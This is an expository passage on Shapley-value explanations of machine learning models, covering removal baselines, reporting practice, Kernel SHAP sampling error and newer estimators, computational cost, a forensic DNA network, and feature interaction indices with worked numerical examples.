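For images and text, the user also has to decide what counts as a feature. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The user can also divide an image into *superpixels*, the regions of similar pixels that LIME uses. Text can be divided into words or into *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Each division creates a different set of players, so a patch's credit is not comparable with a pixel's or a superpixel's.

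Removal then usually means masking, a form of baseline removal. If the mask is black, a patch that is already black gets a credit of exactly 0, however important it is, because removing it changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. But a blurred patch still shows its colours and rough shape, so blurring removes only part of the information.

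Masked images are also unrealistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. The explanation for a real photograph of a dog would then partly reflect how the classifier handles black pixels. Marginal removal can also produce unrealistic images. When Frye and colleagues replaced part of a handwritten digit with pixels from other digits, the results no longer looked like digits. Conditional removal needs a second model to fill in plausible content, and the user has to check that model too.

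With text, the user can delete a token or replace it with a special mask token. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "good" leaves a fragment. Mask tokens appear in the training inputs of networks that learn to fill in masked words, but not in those of networks trained only on complete text. Lundberg and Lee's example avoided these problems because its model used only word counts, and an absent word has a count of 0.

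Sarpong and Commey regard large language models as an open problem for this kind of explanation. The same prompt can produce different answers, and it is unclear whether the natural unit of input is a token, a passage or a whole document. A user can still define a game by choosing one number to explain, such as the probability of a particular next token.

### What to report

Since so much depends on these choices, Sarpong and Commey argue that a Shapley value reported without its removal rule is underdetermined. Their checklist for published explanations has ten items, and four of them define the game:

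- the model and the exact output, such as a probability or log-odds
- the features, including any grouping into patches or tokens
- the baseline or background data, with the number of rows
- the removal rule

Other items cover the sampling method, budget, random seeds and tests of the result. For the hospital's network, a usable statement might read: "SHAP values for the log-odds of high risk, 30 clinical features, marginal removal, 100 background rows drawn at random from discharged patients, Kernel SHAP with 2,108 coalitions." A reader can tell from this that the explanation compares the patient with discharged patients and that some of the completed records may be unrealistic.

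Researchers currently disagree on whether to report marginal or conditional values by default. For tree models on tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal values and discussing conditional ones when the correlations are structural, for instance when one column is a function of another. The developers of *shapr* prefer conditional values because they think the model's output on implausible inputs has little practical relevance. Anyone who reports conditional values should say how they estimated the conditional distribution. When correlations are strong and there is enough compute, calculating both versions shows how much of an explanation depends on the removal rule.

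Readers can misinterpret SHAP values even when they have a complete technical description. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old and 0 for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would rise with age. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk falls instead, because changing a patient's age also changes the SHAP values of the other features. The doctor's conclusion is safe only if the model is additive (it sums separate effects of single features) or is nearly additive among similar patients.

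As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose that the system's provider prepare an "explanation card". It plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, with a band showing how far the prediction can move when only age changes. A wide band means the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. They suggest that such cards could help providers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. This requirement applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

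## Sampling error and the number of model calls

Kernel SHAP usually works from a sample of coalitions, so two runs on the same game can give different explanations for the same patient, and both can be far from the exact values.

In the running example, suppose Kernel SHAP draws only {fever}, {cough} and {age}, besides the empty and full coalitions that it always uses. The three drawn coalitions have values 5, 5 and 1. Since the four credits must add up to 3, these values are just enough to determine them. The regression returns 5 for fever, 5 for cough, 1 for age and −8 for the record number, which the model ignores. If the third draw is {record number} instead of {age}, the regression returns (5, 5, −7, 0). The exact values are (1, 1, 1, 0).

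Checking the sum or the fit would not reveal these errors. Both wrong answers add up to 3, because the regression enforces that sum for any sample, and both fit their sampled coalitions perfectly.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

The complement of a coalition contains exactly the features that the coalition leaves out. Suppose Kernel SHAP also evaluates the complements of {fever}, {cough} and {age}. The complement of {fever} has the value 6 and the full coalition has the value 3, so this evaluation gives an estimate of 3 − 6 = −3 for fever's credit. The coalition {fever} gives an estimate of 5. The least-squares fit assigns fever the average of these two estimates, which is 1.

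| Coalition | Value | Complement | Value | Suggested credits | Fitted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 5 | Cough, age, record number | 6 | 5 and −3 | 1 |
| Cough | 5 | Fever, age, record number | 6 | 5 and −3 | 1 |
| Age | 1 | Fever, cough, record number | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The record number gets what remains of the 3 points, which is 0. Six evaluations have produced the exact values.

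Covert and Lee proposed this technique for Kernel SHAP under the name *paired sampling*. They could prove that it reduces the error only for a simplified version of the estimator and for games that meet a certain condition. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found the general reason. Any game is the sum of two parts, where Sᶜ is the complement of S:

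- the *odd* part, ( v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ) / 2, which changes sign when S and Sᶜ trade places
- the *even* part, ( v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ) / 2, which stays the same

Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the game, because the even part contributes 0 to each of them. When an order of adding the features is reversed, the features that came after fever come before it, so fever joins the complement of the coalition it completed in the original order. In an even game, a coalition and its complement have equal values, so fever's credit in the reversed order is minus its credit in the original one. Every order has a reverse, so fever's average credit over all orders is 0.

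In the running example, the odd part is −1.5 plus one point for each of fever, cough and age in the coalition. The even part is 1.5, plus 4 whenever the coalition contains exactly one of the two symptoms. The joint effect of fever and cough, which made the linear function fit so badly, is therefore entirely in the even part, which does not affect Shapley values.

Pairing each coalition with its complement keeps the even part out of the regression. The linear function's predictions for the two always add up to v(∅) + v(all), because each credit appears in exactly one of them. Changing the credits can therefore change only the difference between the predictions, so only the odd part affects the fit. Without the complement, the regression fits the credits to the whole value of 5 for {fever}, although 5.5 points of it are even and only −0.5 is odd.

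Pairing can still leave some error. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a proof by Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) that paired Kernel SHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two features, but an interaction of three features has an odd part that a linear function cannot match. In the earlier variant, the score is 1 for a patient over 60 with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The same three pairs give fever, cough and age ½ each and the record number −½, but the exact values are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 0. Pairing also halves the number of independent draws, so unpaired sampling could do better in some games, though Fumagalli and colleagues found no dataset where it did in tests with 10,000 evaluations.

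### Bias, variance and when to stop

Repeated runs of Kernel SHAP with different samples give estimates that scatter around an average. The scatter is the estimator's *variance*, and the distance from that average to the exact value is its *bias*. Using more samples in each run reduces both, but a biased estimator would still be systematically wrong at any realistic number of model calls, so variance and bias need separate checks.

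Kernel SHAP's bias is hard to derive because the method estimates both the matrix and the vector in the regression solution from the same sample, then multiplies the inverse of the matrix by the vector. Covert and Lee noticed that the matrix doesn't depend on the model, so it can be calculated exactly. Their *unbiased* variant uses the exact matrix and estimates only the vector. Its expected value is provably the Shapley value, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples.

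The unbiased variant was much worse than the original. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a census dataset 250 times with each estimator, and the original had almost no bias and far lower variance. They then counted the samples that four estimators needed for equal accuracy over 100 predictions in each of four datasets. The table gives these counts relative to the best estimator.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
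|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average. The models tested were tree ensembles and a logistic regression, so the exact speedups may differ for neural networks.

The running example shows how an exact matrix can make the estimates worse. With the six paired coalitions in the first table, the unbiased variant gives 0.60 each to fever, cough and age, and 1.21 to the record number. Its matrix covers all 14 coalitions in their proper proportions, but its list comes from only six of them. The original method computes both from the same six coalitions, so their sampling errors largely cancel. In a perfectly linear game they would cancel completely, and any sample large enough to determine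 the credits would give them exactly.

Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation among the credits falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest credits. A formula gives the standard deviations for the unbiased variant. For the original, the user can split the run into batches, compute a separate estimate from each and see how much they differ. With ten batches, the variance of the full run's estimate is about a tenth of the variance between batches. This assumes that the original's variance also falls in proportion to 1/n, which Covert and Lee observed but could not prove.

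The same rule predicts how long a run will take. If the largest standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 samples, reducing it to 1% takes 25 times as many, or 25,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, these forecasts were somewhat too high early in a run and became more accurate as it went on. A small standard deviation means only that the estimate is close to the Shapley values of the chosen game, not that the background data or the removal rule were suitable.

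### Better weights, samples and fits

A linear game would have no sampling error, so the error must come from the part of the game that the linear function cannot match. Later methods reduce this error by weighting or choosing the coalitions more carefully, or by fitting a more flexible function.

The smallest change is to the weights. The original procedure draws coalitions at random and weights each by how often it was drawn. One coalition of three features may then count twice as much as another by chance, although the Shapley kernel gives them equal weight. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replaced these counts with fixed weights that are equal for all sampled coalitions of the same size. On tabular data, their best procedure needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library's version to reach the same accuracy.

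Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, still fits a linear function but changes which coalitions are sampled. In a regression, the *leverage* of a data point measures how strongly it can influence the solution. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, sampling by leverage here means choosing every coalition size with equal probability. With ten features, each of the nine sizes between the empty and full coalitions has an 11% chance of being chosen. The original Kernel SHAP draws coalitions of one feature 20% of the time and coalitions of five only 7%. Leverage SHAP also samples coalitions in pairs and never draws the same pair twice.

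Regression MSR, by Witter and colleagues (2025), fits a tree ensemble instead. The trees learn to predict v from the coalition, given as a list of which features are in and which are out, rather than from the patient's data. Tree SHAP can then quickly compute exact Shapley values for this proxy of the game, even if the model being explained is a neural network. But the proxy will not match the game perfectly, so its Shapley values would stay slightly wrong even with unlimited samples.

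Regression MSR corrects this using the linearity property of Shapley values. The game is the sum of the proxy and a remainder that the proxy misses, so the game's Shapley values are the sum of the proxy's and the remainder's. Maximum sample reuse, a Monte Carlo method that uses every evaluation for all the features at once, estimates the remainder's values. Because the remainder is small, the error in this estimate is also small. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, the correction reduced the proxy's mean squared error about twelvefold for DistilBERT, a language network, and between four- and fivefold for a vision transformer, an image network.

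Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, combines a flexible fit with the discovery about odd and even parts:

1. Sample coalitions in pairs and fit a tree ensemble to their values.
2. Use the trees to find the most important odd terms, which involve one feature, three features, five features and so on.
3. Fit a regression with only those terms and the single features, and compute its Shapley values.

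The terms come from the Fourier basis, where the term for a group T equals +1 if the coalition contains an even number of T's features and −1 otherwise. This term is an odd function exactly when T has an odd number of features, so leaving out the even terms loses nothing. OddSHAP allows about one term for every ten evaluations, because too many terms would make the regression overfit the sample. If the budget is below ten evaluations per feature, it returns the trees' Shapley values.

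With about 100 evaluations per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight games, at 1.50, followed by Regression MSR at 2.62 and Leverage SHAP at 3.25. But only two of the eight games came from neural networks, and Regression MSR was slightly more accurate on both. OddSHAP's clear wins were on tree ensembles with 30 or more features.

In the same tests, a method by Zhou and colleagues (2025) that assumes groups of five or more features have no joint effects beat OddSHAP on most of the tree ensembles at comparable budgets. On the two networks, however, its error was 35 to 40 times as large as OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that these interactions are negligible in the trees but substantial in the networks. An assumption that works for trees can therefore fail on a network even when the goal is only one score per feature.

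### Choosing coalitions from earlier results

All of these methods use a sampling rule set before any results are available. The rule distinguishes coalitions at most by size, so a coalition that separates two important features is as likely to be drawn as one that separates two irrelevant ones. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses each coalition based on the previous evaluations.

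ShaplEIG models the game with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the value of every coalition and the uncertainty of each prediction. The process assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns from the data how much each feature matters for that similarity. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. A simpler rule is to pick the coalition with the most uncertain value, but knowing that value may help little in predicting the others. In the experiments, this rule often did worse than random sampling.

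Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 games, three of them from image networks, with budgets of up to 512 evaluations. It was at least as accurate as every established method except over short ranges of budgets, and only Regression MSR sometimes matched it. But ShaplEIG refits its Gaussian process after every evaluation, or on a schedule for larger games. The refitting is worthwhile when each evaluation means retraining a model, but rarely when it means running a fast one.

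*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adaptive choice and removes most of the overhead. It evaluates coalitions in pairs and models only the odd part of the game, so one odd value replaces each pair of observations. This makes the central matrix four times smaller and the main calculation on it up to eight times faster. ShapleyOG refits the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and between refits it updates its earlier results instead of recomputing them. It also replaces one of ShaplEIG's slowest formulas with a numerical integral that computers can evaluate in parallel.

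In a test with up to 2,048 evaluations, these changes reduced the overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634. The largest reduction was on a tree ensemble with 111 features, from 23 hours to 51 seconds. For the four vision and language networks, the overhead fell from between one and two hours to less than half a minute. Accuracy stayed about the same on average, but the error rose by almost half in one game and fell by almost half in another.

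The next table compares five estimators on DistilBERT, which classified film reviews, and three image classifiers. The features were 14 text tokens for DistilBERT, 14 image regions for ResNet18, and 16 patches each for ViT and DINOv2. Each cell shows the typical error after 256 evaluations, then after 2,048. The percentages are square roots of the squared errors that Rundel and colleagues report, so 10% means that the vector of errors is a tenth as long as the vector of exact Shapley values.

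| Estimator | DistilBERT | ResNet18 | ViT | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, unpaired | 18%, 4.5% | 21%, 5.4% | 36%, 11% | 46%, 12% |
| Leverage SHAP | 15%, 3.5% | 14%, 3.5% | 22%, 6.1% | 26%, 6.5% |
| Regression MSR | 15%, 2.1% | 8.0%, 0.8% | 18%, 3.3% | 18%, 2.8% |
| OddSHAP | 16%, 2.7% | 9.1%, 0.7% | 18%, 3.5% | 19%, 3.5% |
| ShapleyOG | 14%, 2.2% | 4.2%, 0.2% | 16%, 2.3% | 19%, 2.5% |

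All four newer methods beat plain Kernel SHAP in every column. For ViT, ShapleyOG was as accurate after 1,024 evaluations as Kernel SHAP was after 8,192. ShapleyOG was also clearly more accurate than Regression MSR on ResNet18 and ViT, but about equal to it on DistilBERT and less accurate on DINOv2 at the smallest and largest budgets. In another game, which used a forest-fire dataset with TabPFN-3 (a neural network for tables) as the model, the simpler Leverage SHAP had the lowest error at every budget.

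The networks in this comparison had at most 20 features, because measuring the errors required exact values, which could only be computed by evaluating every coalition. The games with 64 or more features all came from tree ensembles, for which Tree SHAP computes the exact values. The accuracy of these estimators on networks with many features is therefore largely untested.

Whether adaptive choice saves time depends on how long each evaluation takes. For DINOv2, ShapleyOG's own calculations took about 41 seconds for 2,048 evaluations. If each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, the evaluations add only 20 seconds, and the user would do better to run OddSHAP with a larger budget. At 0.1 seconds each, they add 205 seconds, and adaptive choice is worth the overhead. Averaged over 14 games, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time when an evaluation took at least 0.1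 seconds. This holds for budgets of up to several thousand evaluations. The overhead grows faster than the budget, and for the larger games it reached about 15 minutes at 8,192 evaluations.

### What an explanation costs

An "evaluation" in these comparisons is one coalition, so the total time for one prediction is

coalitions × background rows × seconds per call

For a network with 30 features, the SHAP library's default budget is 2,108 coalitions. With 100 background rows and a millisecond per call, one explanation takes 2,108 × 100 × 0.001 = 211 seconds, or about three and a half minutes. Explaining 10,000 predictions takes about 24 days. The table compares this with alternatives, including a slower image network that needs only one call per coalition because removed patches are masked.

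| Set-up | Coalitions | Background rows | Seconds per call | One prediction | 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 features, default budget | 2,108 | 100 | 0.001 | 3.5 minutes | 24 days |
| Same, with fewer coalitions | 512 | 100 | 0.001 | 51 seconds | 5.9 days |
| Same, with fewer rows | 2,108 | 10 | 0.001 | 21 seconds | 2.4 days |
| 16 image patches, masked | 2,080 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.7 minutes | 12 days |

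These figures assume that the calls run one after another. Graphics processors can handle many inputs at once, and separate machines can explain separate predictions, so the waiting time may be much shorter. The regression adds little time. As Olsen and Jullum point out, the matrix that turns coalition values into credits does not depend on the input, so a user who samples the same coalitions for all 10,000 predictions can compute it just once.

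The second and third rows of the table both reduce the number of model calls, but with different consequences. Using fewer coalitions increases the sampling error, which the user can measure with batches and partly offset with a better estimator. Using fewer background rows changes the game itself, and sampling more coalitions will not show whether the ten remaining people are representative. The number of background rows also determines whether adaptive sampling is worthwhile. A single one-millisecond model call is far too fast for ShapleyOG to help, but evaluating a coalition on 100 background rows in sequence takes a tenth of a second.

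### A network with 31,200 inputs

When a network has thousands of inputs, even a good estimator needs too many evaluations, and the usual remedy is to group the inputs. *A novel application of Shapley values for large multidimensional time-series data* (Elborough, Taylor and Humphries, 2024) does this for a network that reads DNA profiles. Forensic Science SA, a laboratory in South Australia, replaced one of its two human readers with this network in 2021. A profile has six lanes, one for each fluorescent dye, with 5,200 measurements per lane. The network classifies each of the 31,200 points as real DNA, background noise or one of several kinds of artefact. The laboratory may have to defend these classifications in court.

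Treating every point as a feature would mean 2³¹²⁰⁰ coalitions. But the network classifies a point using only a window of 201 measurements in each lane, so everything outside that window can be left alone. Elborough and colleagues then narrowed the search in three rounds:

1. Treat the six lanes as six features, evaluate all 64 coalitions and keep the two lanes with the credits furthest from zero.
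2. Split each of those lanes into three blocks and evaluate all 64 coalitions of the six blocks. Keep the two most important blocks.
3. Split those two blocks into three again and compute the final six credits.

This takes 192 evaluations, each needing only one model call because the method removes a block by setting it to zero. The final blocks are about 23 measurements wide, roughly the width of a peak in the profile. In one example, the network classified a small peak in the fourth lane as a "pull-up", a false peak caused by a strong signal in another lane. The middle block of the sixth lane got a credit of 0.94 out of a possible 1, and the peak's own block got −0.03. This agrees with how human experts recognise a pull-up.

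Because every round uses all 64 coalitions, the credits within a round have no sampling error, but the search can still miss something. If one part of a lane pushes the output up and another part pushes it down equally, the lane's credit in the first round can be close to 0, and the method then never divides that lane further. Keeping more blocks reduces this risk, but computing time rises quickly. An explanation took one second on a laptop with a powerful graphics card with two blocks per round, and 22 seconds with four, because splitting four blocks creates 12 features and 4,096 coalitions. Elborough and colleagues compared the results with expert judgement but not with Shapley values for a finer division, so they did not measure how often the search misses something.

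They also state that explaining an entire profile takes less than an hour, but at one second per point, 31,200 points would take almost nine hours. They expect analysts to query only a few disputed peaks, which takes seconds.

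## Interaction values: what one score per feature leaves out

Better sampling makes SHAP values more accurate, but even exact SHAP values give each feature only one number. In the running example, fever, cough and age get 1 each and the record number gets 0. Now take a second model that simply adds one point each for a fever, a cough and being over 60. The patient scores 3 on this model too, and the SHAP values are again 1, 1, 1 and 0. But the two models differ as soon as the patient's symptoms change:

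| Symptoms of a patient over 60 | Running example | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 3 | 3 |
| Fever only | 6 | 2 |
| Cough only | 6 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

In the running example, the two symptoms offset each other, so the patient's score doubles if the cough clears up. In the plain sum, each symptom adds 1 whether or not the other is present, so the score drops to 2. SHAP values average over the cases where the other symptom is present and where it is absent, so they are the same for both models.

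Lundberg and colleagues included a similar pair of models in a user study. They asked 33 people to divide the scores from small decision trees among three symptoms, one of which the trees ignored. In one tree, fever and cough added 2 points each. Another tree added the same points, plus 6 more if the patient had exactly one of the two symptoms. A patient with both symptoms scored 4 on either tree, so each symptom's Shapley value was 2 in both trees. The participants' consensus matched the Shapley values in all 12 cases of the study, but participants could assign blame only to single symptoms, so they could not report a joint effect.

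### Measuring a joint effect

The *discrete derivative* of a pair of features i and j is the effect of adding both to a coalition S, minus the effects of adding each one alone. Written out, it is

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For fever and cough, starting from the empty coalition, this is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. The two symptoms together add 8 points less than the sum of their separate effects. The result is the same if the coalition already contains age, since 3 − 6 − 6 + 1 = −8. In the plain sum, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

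A positive discrete derivative means the features reinforce each other. A negative one can mean they work against each other, as here, or that they are redundant, so having both adds little beyond having one.

This calculation is much older than machine learning. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the study of interactions to farming experiments at Rothamsted in England in the 1840s. These used factorial designs, which test every combination of the factors under study, so they can reveal joint effects that varying one factor at a time cannot.

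For a group G of any size, the discrete derivative also subtracts what the smaller subgroups account for:

Δ_G(S) = Σ (−1)^(|G| − |L|) × v(S ∪ L)

The sum runs over every subset L of G, including the empty set and G itself.

In most models, the discrete derivative depends on which other features are in the coalition. The *Shapley interaction index* is a weighted average over all coalitions S that contain no member of G:

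I(G) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |G| − |S|)! / (n − |G| + 1)! ) × Δ_G(S)

If G is a single feature, this is the formula for the Shapley value. For fever and cough there are four such coalitions. The empty coalition and {age, record number} have weight 1/3 each, and {age} and {record number} have weight 1/6 each. All four discrete derivatives are −8, so the index is also −8.

We can also get this number from fever's Shapley value, which is −3 if cough is always present and 5 if cough is always absent. Subtracting the second from the first gives −8. Lundberg and colleagues' tree algorithm uses this equivalence.

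### The interaction matrix

SHAP interaction values arrange these results in a matrix for one prediction. Each pair's index is split equally between two cells, so the two cells for fever and cough each contain −4. The diagonal contains the *main effects*. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus the sum of the other cells in its row. For fever, this is 1 − (−4) = 5.

| | Fever | Cough | Age | Record number |
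|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough | −4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Record number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to its feature's SHAP value, and the whole matrix adds up to 3. Adding the starting value v(∅), which is 0 here, gives the model's output. For the plain sum, the matrix has 1, 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the two models have different matrices.

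### Competing definitions

The Shapley interaction index has several alternatives. All of them are linear, treat interchangeable features alike and assign zero interaction to a feature that never affects the output, but they differ in their other guarantees.

- The *Shapley interaction index* keeps the link between orders used above. A pair's score is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other feature goes from always absent to always present. The scores for single features already add up to the full difference in output, so the total is usually wrong once the pairs are included.
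- *k-Shapley values* correct this. They keep the index for groups of the largest chosen size k and adjust the smaller groups so that everything adds up. For k = 2, they are the main effects and full pair scores of the SHAP matrix.
- The *Shapley-Taylor index* also adds up. It gives groups smaller than k their discrete derivative at the empty coalition, and groups of size k absorb all the larger interactions.
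- *Faith-Shap* extends Kernel SHAP's regression with a term for every group up to size k. Its scores add up and give the best fit to the game under the Shapley weights.
- The *Banzhaf interaction index* gives every coalition the same weight. Its scores don't add up to the output. For single features, it instead guarantees that merging two features into one gives the merged feature the sum of their scores.

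In the running example, k-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give 5 to fever, 5 to cough, 1 to age and −8 to the pair, because no interaction in the example involves more than two features. The three methods can disagree when larger interactions exist and the explanation stops at pairs.

A hospital alarm uses three warning signs and outputs 1 if at least two are present, and 0 otherwise. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 without the third sign and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages these values over random orders in which the pair counts as a single player. The third sign comes before the pair half of the time, so the index is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. The Shapley-Taylor index orders all three signs separately, so the third sign comes before both others only a third of the time, and the index is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓.

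The table gives the score of each sign, then of each pair, and the total over all three signs and all three pairs.

| Index | Sensitive alarm | Total | Strict alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓, 0 | 1 | ⅓, ½ | 2.5 |
| k-Shapley, k = 2 | ⅓, 0 | 1 | −⅙, ½ | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0, ⅓ | 1 | 0, ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | ⅓, 0 | 1 | −⅙, ½ | 1 |
| Banzhaf | ½, 0 | 1.5 | ¼, ½ | 2.25 |

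Each of the five indices has a weakness here. Shapley-Taylor gives both alarms the same explanation. The other four give every pair an interaction score of zero in the sensitive alarm, as if it added up the signs. k-Shapley and Faith-Shap, which always agree when there are three features, also give each sign a negative score in the strict alarm, although no sign lowers that alarm's output.

The inventors of the indices have made similar complaints about each other's work. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the Shapley interaction index can exaggerate interactions or give them the wrong sign. In the strict alarm, for example, the scores for pairs alone add up to 1.5, although the output is only 1. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, reply that Shapley-Taylor favours the largest groups over smaller ones. Fumagalli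 and colleagues, who extended Kernel SHAP to the Shapley interaction index, criticise Faith-Shap because its scores depend on the chosen k. Tsai and colleagues wanted this dependence because it fits the explanation to the groups the user will see.

No interaction index has become standard because the four conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value allow many ways to score single features and pairs together. Each proposed index therefore needs an additional condition, and none of these is as widely accepted as the original four. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) concludes that even the choice of efficiency condition depends on the context.

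If groups of three were allowed, k-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap would agree on both alarms. All three would give the sensitive alarm 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, and the strict alarm 1 for the triple and nothing else. But a complete explanation of n features has up to 2ⁿ terms, which Fumagalli and colleagues consider unsuitable for interpretation. A user who stops at pairs should therefore report which index they used.

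### Interactions in neural networks

All of these formulas use only the values v(S), so they apply to any game and any model, not only trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) defines the indices for any function that assigns a number to each coalition. For example, the players can be training examples, with v(S) as the accuracy of a model trained only on S.

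Researchers have also computed exact interaction values for neural networks by evaluating every coalition. Fumagalli and colleagues did this for a house-price network with 8 features, which takes 256 coalitions, and for an image network with 16 patches, which takes 65,536. They needed the exact values to check their estimates.

The house-price network valued one property at $454,000. SHAP values gave positive credit to both its longitude and its latitude. When pairs of features were also scored, latitude's own contribution almost vanished, and most of its credit moved to the latitude-longitude pair. This makes sense because the two coordinates together place the property in San Francisco, while latitude alone gives only a line around the globe.

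In a language network that rated film reviews, the word "forget" alone made the rating more negative, but the pair "never" and "forget" made it much more positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one score assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, although the positive meaning comes from the double negative.

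SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, estimates interactions for inputs with up to about a thousand features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Kang and colleagues used it on a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", which a matrix of pairwise interactions could not show directly. This interaction suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

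### How much additive scores miss

Tsang and colleagues argue that modern networks depend on interactions, so a full explanation of their decisions must include them. A few striking examples don't establish this. A better test is to remove random sets of features, record the network's outputs and measure how well an additive function can reproduce them, usually with R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the function explains.

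In the running example, the best additive fit has an R² of 0.16, and adding a term for the pair of fever and cough raises it to 1. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes the same kind of measure for features inside a network, expressed as the share left unexplained, which in this example would be 0.84 without the pair term and 0 with it.

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random maskings of each input. They used DistilBERT to classify film reviews and the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 to answer questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP and the film reviews. A dash means the fit required too much computation.

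| Task | Number of features | Additive | With pairs | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – |

For film reviews, additive scores leave between 16% and 32% of the variation unexplained, and adding pair scores explains about 70% of that remainder. For the question-answering tasks, additive scores leave more than half unexplained, and at least a third is still unexplained after adding pairs. A matrix of pair scores would therefore be an incomplete account of how Llama answers these questions.

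The additive fits in the table are Banzhaf values, which suit this test because they give every coalition equal weight. SHAP values did far worse, with an R² of 0.62 for the shortest reviews and −17 for the longest. A negative R² means that always guessing the average output would be more accurate. This happens even in the running example, where the exact SHAP values have an R² of −0.68. A low R² therefore means that adding up SHAP values predicts the output for other coalitions poorly, not that the values are wrong.

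More samples would not make up for the interactions that additive scores leave out. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested inputs of 60 to 512 features on four tasks with increasing numbers of maskings. The additive fit stopped improving, while a fit with interactions kept improving and was about 15% to 25% more accurate on average. The interactions also helped identify which features to remove to change the output most.

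On many tabular datasets, however, models with only single-feature and pair effects have matched the best available accuracy, according to several studies cited by Enouen and Liu (2025) in *InstaSHAP*. In their own experiment on classifying birds in photographs, such models were far less accurate than ordinary networks. They suggest training an additive model on the same data before relying on SHAP values. If it is as accurate as the network or reproduces its predictions, the SHAP values are generally trustworthy. Reproducing the predictions is the stronger test, because two equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same patient.

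Scores for single features and pairs may therefore be enough for a hospital's neural network with 30 clinical features, but they often are not enough for language and images. The R² tests are limited, however, because their masked inputs were missing half of the words or patches on average, and a network may combine features differently when it processes complete inputs.

### Too many pairs to read

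Thirty features form 435 pairs, which is already a lot for a doctor to review. The 333 features of the kidney dataset in *Explainable AI for Trees* form 55,278 pairs, and a text of 1,000 words has almost half a million. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand is slow and that the best way to display them differs between text and images.

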